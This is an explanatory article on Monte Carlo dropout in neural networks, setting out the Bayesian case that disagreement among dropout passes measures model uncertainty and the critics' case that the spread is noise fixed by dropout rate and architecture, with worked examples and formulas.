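# Does disagreement among Monte Carlo dropout samples measure real uncertainty or dropout noise?

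## How Monte Carlo dropout turns repeated runs into an uncertainty score

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network is about its output. The user runs a trained network many times on the same input, and each run switches off a different random selection of the network's internal units, so the outputs vary. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is the measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* and argued that the spread approximates a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty about the network's weights. The method is popular partly because it works on existing networks without any change to their design. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, cite a 2024 review of 218 medical-imaging papers in which it was the most common uncertainty method.

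Researchers measure the spread among dropout samples with the same few quantities but disagree about what it means. Defenders of the method think it reflects what the network has not learned. Critics attribute it to dropout randomly switching units off, which makes outputs vary even when there is no real uncertainty. Others ask only whether the spread is larger when the network is wrong, whatever its cause.

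### Dropout during training

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. In a classifier, the last layer gives a probability for each class. Networks with many weights tend to overfit, which means they fit accidental patterns in the training examples that do not recur in new data. Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) proposed leaving out a random half of the units on each training case, so that no unit could depend on particular other units being present.

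In the method described in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), each training example gets its own mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per unit, and each unit's output is multiplied by its entry. Each entry is zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, independently of the others. The correction from that example then applies only to the "thinned" network of surviving units. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights, and training rarely or never samples any particular one. In their experiments, a dropout rate of 0.5 was often best for internal units and 0.2 for inputs.

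In ordinary use, dropout is off. Each unit then receives signals from all the units before it, so the software multiplies the weights by the probability that a unit is kept during training, which returns the totals to their average training level. Suppose a unit receives four weighted signals of 1.0, −1.0, 1.2 and 0.6, which total 1.8. With a dropout rate of 0.5, a mask that removes the second signal gives 2.8, and one that removes the last two gives 0. The average over all sixteen possible masks is 0.9, the same total that a single run gives with the weights halved.

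This shortcut is exact for one unit's sum but only approximate for a whole network with non-linear layers. Srivastava and colleagues tested the approximation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by drawing random masks for each test image and averaging the predictions of the resulting thinned networks. They needed about 50 masks to match the shortcut's error rate, and further masks lowered the error only slightly, well within one standard deviation. Repeated runs were therefore already in the literature in 2014 as a computationally heavy way to get a better average. Gal and Ghahramani also used the spread of the predictions.

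### From passes to a spread

Monte Carlo dropout takes the trained network, holds its weights fixed and leaves dropout on. The steps for one input are these:

1. Draw a fresh mask for every layer that uses dropout.
2. Run the network on the input with that mask and record the output. This is one pass.
3. Repeat until there are T passes, drawing each mask independently.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
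5. Measure how far the T outputs lie from one another. This is the disagreement.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the result with twelve images of a digit 1, each rotated further than the last. Their network applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 before its last layer, and they made 100 passes per image. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the middle images, the probability for a class could land almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the dropout mask. Gal and Ghahramani thought it unreasonable to return the label 5 for these images and suggested asking a person instead. Most practical uses still work this way, with the system answering when the passes agree and referring the input to someone when they do not.

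When the output is a number rather than a class, the usual score is the variance of the T outputs. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for the noise in the data, but it is the same for every input, so only the variance across passes makes the score differ between inputs. T passes take T times as much computation as one, although parallel hardware can run them at the same time.

### The scores

For a classifier with two classes, let pₜ be the probability of the first class on pass t. The T probabilities give an average prediction, m, and four uncertainty scores:

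- Average prediction: m = (1/T) Σ pₜ
- Variance: V = (1/T) Σ (pₜ − m)²
- Predictive entropy: H(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m)
- Expected entropy: E = (1/T) Σ H(pₜ)
- Mutual information: I = H(m) − E

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability across classes, and is calculated by summing −p ln p over them. With two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when both have 0.5. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction across passes, while expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual passes. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it is zero if all passes give the same probabilities.

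Suppose a network classifies three images of handwritten digits as either 1 or 7. On image A, every pass gives 7 a probability of 0.5. On image B, half the passes give 7 a probability of 0.1 and half give it 0.9. On image C, every pass gives 7 a probability of 0.99, but the digit is a 1.

| | A: always 0.5 | B: 0.1 or 0.9 | C: always 0.99, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
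| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

A and B have the same average, so their predictive entropy is the same. Their mutual information and variance, the two measures of disagreement, are different. These two measures also tend to rise and fall together. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, expanded the mutual information as a series and found that its first term is the variance summed over the classes. For image B that sum is 0.32, close to the full mutual information of 0.368. Smith and Gal consider variance the more ad hoc measure and offer the expansion as a reason it still works fairly well in practice.

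Published systems report different scores. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) sort telescope detections into real events and artefacts in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*. They pass each image through two networks under many dropout masks, average all the probabilities and use the variance around that average as the score. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, who work on brain tumours, use the entropies.

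### Three kinds of uncertainty

The choice of score depends on what the user wants to know, and "uncertainty" covers at least three things here.

Input ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, is doubt that remains however much training data there is, because the input fits more than one answer. Smith and Gal give the example of a model that predicts coin flips, which can do no better than 0.5 for each side even after training on a million more flips. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training data. The data leave several settings of the weights plausible, and those settings give different answers. More data would narrow them down. Decision uncertainty is the probability that the answer the system acts on is wrong for this input, whatever the reason.

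On the standard reading, expected entropy measures input ambiguity, mutual information and variance measure model uncertainty, and predictive entropy measures the total of the two. Some researchers doubt that the entropies separate so cleanly. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used the split with a different kind of Bayesian network to choose the data points most worth learning from. An input that is merely ambiguous is a poor choice because the model learns little from its label.

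If the scrawl in Image A really is halfway between a 1 and a 7, then 0.5 is the right prediction, every thinned network gives it, and disagreement is zero. Zero is correct because the network has nothing more to learn about this image. Disagreement is not meant to measure ambiguity in the input, so a low mutual information for this image is no objection to Monte Carlo dropout, though a high one would be.

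None of the scores measures decision uncertainty exactly. On image A, the system must still choose an answer, and it will be wrong half the time on images like it even though the passes don't disagree. The closest to a direct estimate is one minus the confidence, where confidence is the averaged probability of the chosen answer. That gives 0.5 for A and B and 0.01 for C. With two classes, predictive entropy ranks inputs in the same order as one minus the confidence, so the extra passes help a user who ranks cases by predictive entropy only through the change that averaging makes to the confidence.

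Image C is a confident error, with a wrong answer and every score at or near its minimum. With an average prediction of 0.99, no pattern of passes could have shown much disagreement. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, which limits it to 0.056 here, compared with 0.368 for image B. The variance is also limited to 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Whether the low scores are a failure depends on their purpose. If they are meant to catch wrong answers, they have missed one. If they are meant to measure model uncertainty, we first need to know whether more training data would have changed the prediction, which the passes alone cannot show.

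### Two meanings of sampling noise

The complaint that Monte Carlo dropout is "just sampling noise" can mean two quite different things, and only one of them is controversial.

The first is the error from making too few passes. The masks are random, so two users who each make 20 passes on the same input will get slightly different averages and spreads. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give the size of this error. If the outputs under all possible masks have variance σ², the average of T independent passes has variance σ²/T, so its typical error is σ/√T. For image B, σ is 0.4, so the average of 20 passes is typically off by about 0.4/√20, or 0.09. Halving that to 0.045 takes 80 passes.

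*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) proves that, for independently drawn masks, the error in the measured spread also generally shrinks as one over the square root of T. For outputs that follow a bell curve, Pim and Pryer's formula gives a typical error of about a third of the true variance when T is 20. Mutual information is also too low on average when there are few passes. One pass always gives zero because there is no second output to compare. Two passes on image B give zero half the time, when both masks fall on the same side, and 0.368 the other half, so the average is 0.184, half the true figure.

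In practice this problem is manageable. *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) compared an object-detection network's certainty scores at various numbers of passes with its scores at 100. The gap was largest below 10 passes, narrowed up to about 40 and then stayed roughly level. In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), uncertainty estimates for rotation and translation errors improved most between 5 and 25 passes, and the paper settled on 25. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes for binary classifiers and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Gal and Ghahramani ran 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but thought 10 were enough for a reasonable estimate. The right number varies with the task and the score, but a few dozen passes usually give most of the improvement, and anyone who doubts a result can run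 more.

The second meaning concerns the spread that the masks themselves cause, which more passes do not reduce. Pim and Pryer also show that the sample variance, when divided by T − 1 instead of T, has an expected value of σ² for any T of at least 2. Twenty passes on image B give a variance of roughly 0.16, and twenty thousand give a more precise estimate of the same value. The weights and input are fixed, so only the masks vary from pass to pass, and σ² measures how much this network's output on this input depends on which units are dropped.

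Pim and Pryer follow Gal and Ghahramani in treating that quantity as model uncertainty, though they note that the Bayesian approximation is inexact and that the dropout rate or the architecture can distort the estimates. Critics regard much of it as dropout noise, meaning spread that comes from the masks and tracks neither the ambiguity of the input nor the model's lack of knowledge. Both sides can agree that the variance for image B is 0.16, and can estimate it more precisely with more runs, but they disagree about whether it would fall if the network were trained on more handwritten 1s and 7s.

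## The case that disagreement approximates Bayesian uncertainty

Gal and Ghahramani treat each dropout mask as a random draw from an approximation to the posterior, the distribution over the network's weights given the training data. A posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, so if the approximation is good, the variance for image B should generally fall as the network is trained on more 1s and 7s.

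### Fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. A Bayesian analysis keeps every possible setting and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior, p(ω), which says how plausible the weights ω are before any data arrive. It then uses the likelihood, p(D | ω), which says how probable the training data D would be if ω were the right setting. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

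p(ω | D) = p(D | ω) p(ω) / p(D)

The prediction for a new input is the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by the posterior. The spread among those predictions is the model uncertainty.

The obstacle is computing p(D), which requires adding up the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. Linear regression has a formula for this sum, but neural networks do not. Brute force is infeasible because trying just ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, and modern networks have far more weights.

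Variational inference avoids the sum. The analyst picks a simpler family of distributions, q(ω), with adjustable parameters, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Since p(D) does not depend on q, the search only has to minimise

−E[log p(D | ω)] + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)),

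where E is the average over weights drawn from q. The first term is low when weights drawn from q explain the data well, and the second is low when q stays close to the prior. An impossible sum has become an optimisation problem, which is what neural-network software is built to solve.

Researchers had been trying this on neural networks since the 1990s, often by giving each weight its own bell curve with a learned mean and width. As Gal and Ghahramani point out, that doubles the number of parameters for a network of the same size, while their choice of q adds none.

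### How dropout training becomes variational inference

Under Gal and Ghahramani's q, the row of weights that carries one unit's output to the next layer equals its learned values with probability 1 − p and is all zeros with probability p, independently for each unit. Zeroing the row has the same effect as switching off the unit, so drawing weights from q is the same as drawing a mask with dropout rate p. In a blog post on his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning (PhD Thesis)* (2016), Gal explains that holding one mask fixed across all inputs gives one function drawn from the approximate posterior over functions.

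The derivation then recovers the ordinary training loss in four steps:

1. Assume that each observed output is the network's output plus bell-shaped noise with variance 1/τ. The negative log-likelihood of one example is then (τ/2)(y − ŷ)² plus a constant, where y is the observed value and ŷ the network's output. This is squared error, scaled by τ.
2. Replace the average over q with a single random draw for each training example. The estimate is noisy but right on average, and it is what dropout training already does when it draws a fresh mask for each example.
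3. Give every weight a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with variance 1/l². The KL term is then approximately (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared learned weights, plus constants.
4. Divide everything by Nτ, where N is the number of training examples.

Leaving out the bias terms, the result is

(1/2N) Σ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² + λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nτ),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared learned weights. This is the usual dropout loss with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. For classification, the squared error becomes the negative log of the probability given to the correct class, which is also the standard loss. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, concludes that anyone who has trained a network with dropout has already fitted q, and needs only to sample from it.

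The mathematics is least tidy in step 3, because a row that is exactly zero or exactly m has an infinite KL divergence from a smooth prior. Gal and Ghahramani therefore replace the two points with extremely narrow bell curves and assume a large number of units. Gal also shows that a prior restricted to a finite set of weight values satisfies the condition exactly. Critics object to this step among others, but the equivalence is still the standard explanation of the method. For example, *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as the basis for using dropout at prediction time.

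### The predictive mean and variance

Once q is in place, the prediction is the average of the T passes, exactly as in the recipe for Monte Carlo dropout. The predictive variance for a numerical output has two parts:

predictive variance = 1/τ + variance across passes

The first part, 1/τ, is the constant variance of the noise in the data. Rearranging the formula for λ gives 1/τ = 2Nλ / ((1 − p)l²). With 1,000 training examples, a weight decay of 0.0001, a dropout rate of 0.5 and l = 1, the noise variance is 0.4. If the outputs for some input have a variance of 0.1 across passes, the total variance is 0.5, but only the 0.1 represents uncertainty about the weights.

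Gal argues that the spread among samples can depend on the training data even though the dropout rate stays the same throughout training. The fixed rate sets the amount of randomness in the weights but not in the output, because later layers transform the noise from earlier ones. Training can shape that transformation so that the same masks produce a wide spread on one input and a narrow spread on another.

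### Why training reduces disagreement near the data

A simple identity shows one way this happens, without any Bayesian argument. Under squared loss, for any one training example,

average loss over masks = (error of the mean prediction)² + variance across masks.

Suppose the correct output is 1 and two equally likely dropout masks give 0.8 and 1.6. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. This average is the sum of the squared error of the mean prediction (1.2), which is 0.04, and the variance of the two predictions, which is 0.16. Dropout training minimises this sum, so at the training inputs it penalises disagreement between masks as directly as it penalises error in the mean prediction.

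Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, work out the variance term for a network with one hidden layer. With a single output, and with surviving units scaled up to compensate for the missing ones, it is

variance at x = (p / (1 − p)) Σ (uⱼ aⱼ(x))²,

where aⱼ(x) is the output of unit j on input x and uⱼ is the weight that carries it to the final output. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) derives the same kind of penalty for deeper networks.

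Under this formula, a network can lower its disagreement without changing its prediction by spreading its output over more units. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the factor in front is 1, so the variance of an output of 1 is 1 if a single unit supplies all of it and 0.01 if a hundred units supply 0.01 each. Arora and colleagues found that dropout favours networks whose units contribute about equally, and measured more even contributions at higher dropout rates in networks trained to tell handwritten 4s from 7s.

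Classifiers have no such exact split, but training similarly penalizes disagreement among masks. If image B were a training example with the label 7, the network would give the correct class a probability of 0.1 under half the masks and 0.9 under the other half. The average loss would be 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a network that gave 0.5 under every mask. The average loss equals the loss at the average probability only when all masks give the correct class the same probability.

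Training therefore pushes the thinned networks to agree where there are data. On an unfamiliar input, a few units may dominate because training did not balance them there, and the thinned networks are freer to differ. This is the most intuitive argument for reading disagreement as model uncertainty, but it is weaker for unfamiliar inputs than for training inputs. The loss contains a term that lowers disagreement at the training inputs but no term that raises it elsewhere. Thinned networks share all their weights, so they may also agree far from the data. Gal examined linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison, but the claim that deep networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs needs experiments.

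### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani's experiments date from 2015 and 2016 and mostly used small datasets. Their main numerical test covered ten regression benchmarks, from 308 measurements of yacht hulls to 515,345 songs whose release year the network had to predict. They used networks of 50 hidden units with dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.005, and compared dropout with an earlier variational method by Graves and with probabilistic backpropagation, another way of approximating the posterior. Most results are averages over 20 random splits into training and test data.

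They reported the typical size of the error (root mean square error) and the predictive log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability density that the model gave to the true value. A model scores badly on the second measure if it is confidently wrong or needlessly vague. Four of the ten benchmarks show the pattern:

| Dataset | Error: probabilistic backpropagation | Error: dropout | Log-likelihood: probabilistic backpropagation | Log-likelihood: dropout |
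|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.80 | 1.66 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
| Protein structure | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.02 | 1.11 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

Dropout had the best average log-likelihood on all ten datasets. It had the lowest error on seven, tied for lowest on two, and had a higher error than another method on the yacht dataset. Some of the margins are small. On Boston housing, the two errors differ by only 0.04, while their standard errors are 0.19 and 0.18.

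These scores are weaker evidence about disagreement than they look, because log-likelihood also rewards accurate predictions and a well-chosen noise constant, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on validation data. When they set the dropout rate to zero on Boston housing, which removes all disagreement, the log-likelihood was −2.59, close to the −2.57 of probabilistic backpropagation. Dropout raised the log-likelihood to −2.46 but also lowered the error from 3.07 to 2.97, so some of the gain may have come from better accuracy rather than from disagreement. Accuracy also depended on training and network depth. On energy efficiency, ten times as much training cut dropout's error from 1.66 to 1.09, and adding a second hidden layer as well cut it to 0.47.

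Gal and Ghahramani examined the spread itself in an extrapolation test. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them predict values well beyond the training period. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle. At one distant point, a network with dropout off predicted a plainly unreasonable value with no indication of uncertainty. The same network under Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong, but its predictions varied widely between passes. The predictions of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly over functions, were also widely spread.

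The widening continued with ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but levelled off with tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Arora and colleagues' formula gives the same contrast for one hidden layer, because the variance depends on the size of the units' outputs. Gal and Ghahramani explain the contrast through the Gaussian process that each network approximates, since each type of unit corresponds to a different assumption about how functions behave far from the data.

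In this experiment, the tanh networks with a dropout rate of 0.1 at first showed less uncertainty than those with 0.2, but by the end of training the two were almost indistinguishable. This supports the paper's interpretation, because doubling the rate should have left a visible difference if the masks alone determined the spread. However, the comparison covers only two rates on one small dataset.

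A test on gaps inside the data was less favourable. *Uncertainty Quality*, the fourth chapter of Gal's thesis, reports on networks trained on a solar irradiance record with several stretches removed. Disagreement rose in the gaps, as it should, but Gal writes that the method "underestimates model uncertainty considerably here" and describes the result as a warning about variational methods in general.

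Gal and Ghahramani extended the argument to classification with a series of rotated images of the digit 1. They plotted the raw class scores and the final probabilities from 100 passes. On the middle images, the score ranges for different classes overlapped, so a small change in the dropout mask could change the predicted class. A single pass can hide this because the final softmax step can turn a modest lead in the scores into a probability near 1.

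The last experiment used disagreement to guide exploration. A simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. The baseline agent usually took the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise moved at random. The dropout agent, with a dropout rate of 0.1, made one pass through its network before each move and took the action with the highest estimated value in that pass. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible model from its posterior and acts as if it were true. After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the baseline. It stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to its continued random sampling. Dropout's randomness helped exploration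 in this task, but the experiment doesn't show that the randomness tracked what the agent had yet to learn, because there was no comparison with an equal amount of unrelated noise.

### What Gal and Ghahramani claim

Their claim is about model uncertainty, not ambiguity in the input, so they would expect zero disagreement on image A. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. Even an exact posterior can concentrate on wrong answers if the model or the prior is poor, and an approximate one can miss weight settings that would have given different answers.

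Gal acknowledges that variational inference tends to fit too narrow a distribution, because minimising the KL divergence penalises q heavily for covering weights that the posterior rules out but only lightly for leaving out weights that it allows. He also warns that the spread among dropout samples is not calibrated, meaning that its size has no fixed relation to how often or how far the model is wrong. A standard deviation of 5 suggests serious doubt if most validation examples have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but relative confidence if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. He therefore suggests ranking each new input's standard deviation against those in the validation set.

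In the thesis, Gal also acknowledges that design affects predictive uncertainty, which he says comes from "a combination of model structure, model prior, and approximating distribution". Larger networks tend to give more uncertainty far from the data, and for a network of fixed size, lower dropout rates give less. Gal does not consider this a defect peculiar to dropout, since anyone who uses a Gaussian process also chooses in advance how uncertainty behaves away from the data. In his regression experiments, the approximating distribution seemed to matter least; replacing the on-off masks with Gaussian noise of the same variance gave practically identical uncertainty.

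The Bayesian reading is therefore only as good as the user's choices. Gal advises choosing the dropout rate by the log-likelihood on validation data, which takes the quality of the uncertainty into account. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) cites Gal and Ghahramani for the claim that dropout approximates the Bayesian prediction, but instead selects a rate of 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also accepts the Bayesian interpretation, but calls the approximation "coarse".

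## The case that disagreement is noise set by the network's design

Ian Osband made the main objection to the Bayesian interpretation of dropout in a 2016 workshop note, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, and Osband argued that the distribution dropout samples from does not. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) traces the problem to the form of that distribution. The user fixes the dropout rate in advance, so the data can change the learned weights but not the share of them that dropout removes.

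### A network small enough to solve

Osband's example is a network with K units and no input. Each unit adds its weight to the output if the mask keeps it and nothing otherwise. The network has to match n training targets, whose average is ȳ, with a single number. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2021) corrects Osband's solution for the weights and compares the result with trained networks.

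Nothing distinguishes one unit from another, so they assume that training gives every unit the same weight, w. With r as the dropout rate, the derivation has four steps:

1. A mask keeps K(1 − r) units on average, so the mean output is K(1 − r)w. The variance across masks is Kr(1 − r)w².
2. Training minimises the average squared error, which is (K(1 − r)w − ȳ)² + Kr(1 − r)w² plus a constant for the spread of the targets around ȳ.
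3. The minimum is at w = ȳ / (K(1 − r) + r).
4. Putting this weight back into the variance gives the disagreement of the trained network:

variance across masks = Kr(1 − r)ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)².

With 500 units and an average target of 10, raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the weight from 0.025 to 0.04 and the variance from 0.05 to 0.199. For a network this wide, the formula is almost exactly (r / (1 − r)) ȳ²/K. Arora and colleagues' formula gives the same result when 500 units contribute equally. The critics therefore use the same mathematics as the argument that training reduces disagreement.

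The variance depends on the dropout rate, the number of units and the average target. It does not depend on how widely the targets are scattered. It also does not depend on the number of training examples, n, because repeating every example leaves the average loss unchanged.

Verdoja and Kyrki tested the claim about scatter by training 500-unit networks on 3,200 targets drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10, once with a standard deviation of 1 and once with 10. They then made a million passes through each network.

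| Dropout rate | Variance from the formula | Measured, σ = 1 | Measured, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The variance of the targets rose a hundredfold, while the disagreement rose by about 30% at the lower dropout rate and 16% at the higher. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the departures from the formula to sampling noise, but a million passes estimate a variance to within about 0.1%, so too few passes cannot be the reason. More likely, noisy targets kept the weights from settling on one common value, and unequal weights with the same total give a larger variance.

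### What the spread follows instead

σ is missing because the scatter of the targets adds a term to the training loss that doesn't depend on the weights or masks. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor wider disagreement when labels are noisy.

Noisy labels are a form of input ambiguity, but they also increase model uncertainty because they make the average harder to learn. Disagreement should therefore rise with label noise even if it is meant to measure only model uncertainty. With a weak prior and known noise, the exact posterior variance of the average is σ²/n, which is 0.0003 for the first set of targets and 0.031 for the second. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the measured disagreement was nearly 200 times too large in the first case and about 2.4 times too large in the second. Model uncertainty should have risen a hundredfold along with the noise, and it should fall towards zero as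 n grows, but under the formula disagreement can't change in either way.

Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5, by contrast, quadruples the variance with the same data and nearly the same prediction. Doubling the number of units to 1,000 halves the variance. Verdoja and Kyrki conclude that users have to adjust the rate until the spread matches the model uncertainty, usually by trying several values. This is close to Gal's own advice to choose the rate on validation data. However, a single rate sets the overall scale for all inputs, so tuning it cannot correct a spread that is wide on the wrong inputs.

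The formula also makes disagreement proportional to the square of the output, so a large prediction looks more uncertain than a small one even when both are correct. If a network with 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2 predicts the year 2000, its outputs across masks have a standard deviation of about 45 years. If the user instead records dates as years since 1990, the target is 10 and the standard deviation falls to less than three months, even though changing the units gives the network no new information.

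Verdoja and Kyrki found the same scaling in larger networks with non-linear layers, which they trained on noise-free curves. Disagreement grew with the height of the curve, although every point on it was equally certain. They had already seen this scaling degrade uncertainty estimates in a robot-navigation system. The effect is strongest when dropout comes just before the last linear layer, and non-linear layers after the dropout can weaken it. They therefore suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely in size.

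Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, found a different problem. They wanted uncertainty estimates to guide a game-playing agent's exploration, and they first tried dropout on twenty noisy points from a wavy curve with a gap in the middle. The average prediction went far outside the range of the data in the gap, and the dropout samples had almost no spread where there were data. They saw the same lack of spread in an online demonstration by Gal, in which the targets varied widely but the dropout samples all stayed close to their mean.

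After altering their dropout scheme, Osband and colleagues concluded that the collapse was to be expected. Squared error pulls the network towards the mean of noisy targets, and the samples then stay near that mean. They concede that this need not be a failure to approximate a Gaussian process, since any method that assumes constant noise could behave the same way. They also thought that large networks trained to convergence might fit every point, including outliers, under every dropout mask.

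The collapse is compatible with the result for the small network, whose disagreement cannot fall below a floor set by its design. Training reduces disagreement among the masks at the training inputs as far as the architecture allows, and a flexible network allows a much larger reduction than a single layer of identical units. Neither network's disagreement settles at the width that the number and noisiness of the observations would justify.

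### Training can remove the spread altogether

The small network has no input, so it has only one disagreement value. It therefore cannot be used to test Gal's argument that training can make the same masks produce a wide spread on some inputs and a narrow one on others.

Verdoja and Kyrki's larger network does take an input, and one of their experiments with it counts against the strongest version of the objection. They trained it on 32,000 noisy examples whose average was 0.5 at every input. When the last layer had a bias term, a learned constant that dropout never removes, training set all the weights to zero and stored the 0.5 in the bias. Disagreement disappeared, even though the masks were as random as before. Without the bias term, disagreement was constant, and it was larger at the higher dropout rate.

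So training can change how much the masks spread the output. This gives the Bayesian reading only limited support. Near-zero model uncertainty is reasonable after 32,000 examples, but a bias term would have the same effect with far fewer. If the small network has a bias term, its best solution is to store ȳ there and set every weight to zero, whether ȳ is the average of three targets or three million. The same 3,200 targets can give a variance of 0.05, 0.199 or zero, depending on the dropout rate and whether the network has a bias term.

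Verdoja and Kyrki also say their experiments confirm that disagreement does not depend on the amount of data. The derivation supports this for the one-layer network, but each experiment used a single dataset size, so none tested it.

### Is the dropout distribution a posterior at all?

A different line of criticism compares q with posteriors that have an exact formula. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues built a regression model from ten fixed bumps along a line, each with its own weight. They drew the true weights at random, generated noisy observations and computed the exact posterior, a ten-dimensional bell curve. Each unit in this model has one outgoing weight, so dropping a unit is the same as dropping its weight.

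Dropout can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a model with ten weights, one for each combination of kept and dropped weights. None of them matched the true weights, so the dropout distribution gave the true model a probability of zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, as it was for a single best setting of the weights with no uncertainty. Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

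These infinities are less serious than they look. Any finite set of weight settings gets the same infinite score, even a thousand draws from the exact posterior, which would measure the posterior's spread well. Gal and Ghahramani's version also avoids a probability of exactly zero by replacing each point with a very narrow bell curve.

The positions of the 1,024 points are a more serious problem. The exact posterior has a single peak, but dropout always produces many, which Le Folgoc and colleagues call an artefact of the design. Ten learned numbers determine all the points, because each point is the learned setting with some entries replaced by zero. Each weight is therefore either zero or its learned value, so its spread scales with its size, just as the spread of the predictions scales with the size of the output. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a weight of 3 has a variance of 2.25 even if the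 data determine it precisely, while a weight of 0.1 has a variance of 0.0025 even if the data barely constrain it.

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest treating each weight as having an on-off switch, with the dropout rate as the prior probability that the switch is off. A Bayesian would use the data to revise that probability for each switch, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps drawing the switches from the prior. On this reading, the randomness in the passes comes from a part of the model that was never updated by the data. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) partly addresses this problem by learning the dropout rate through gradient descent along with the weights, which also avoids a compute-intensive search over rates.

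Their example is small and linear, however, so each weight affects the output directly. In a deep network, many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function, so a poor fit to the posterior over weights may not make the spread of predictions equally poor. The example does show that the equivalence between dropout training and variational inference does not guarantee that the best available q is close to the posterior.

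Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) asked in *Variational Bayesian dropout* whether the objective in that equivalence exists. Ghahramani had co-written the original proposal. The objective includes the KL divergence between on-off weights and a smooth prior, which is strictly undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had repaired this by blurring the on-off points slightly, and Gal, in his thesis, had restricted the prior to a grid of values.

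Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs give the same result. As the blur shrinks or the grid becomes finer, the divergence grows without limit, but the growing part is the same for every setting of the learned weights. Subtracting it leaves a finite quantity, which they call the quasi-KL divergence, and dropout training already uses its gradients. This makes the derivation sound. Their more damaging result, that the true posterior is not a proper distribution, concerns a variant with Gaussian noise and an unusual prior, and does not apply to ordinary dropout.

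With this repair, the objective may be a less reliable guide for choosing priors and noise levels. In standard variational inference, the objective is a lower bound on the log probability of the data, so users can compare these settings by it. The quasi-KL objective has a different bound, and optimising the settings with it may favour values that suit dropout over values that suit the data. Hron and colleagues think this may explain why dropout users have to tune the settings by validation error. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a sensible approximation to the posterior.

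### The choice of layers

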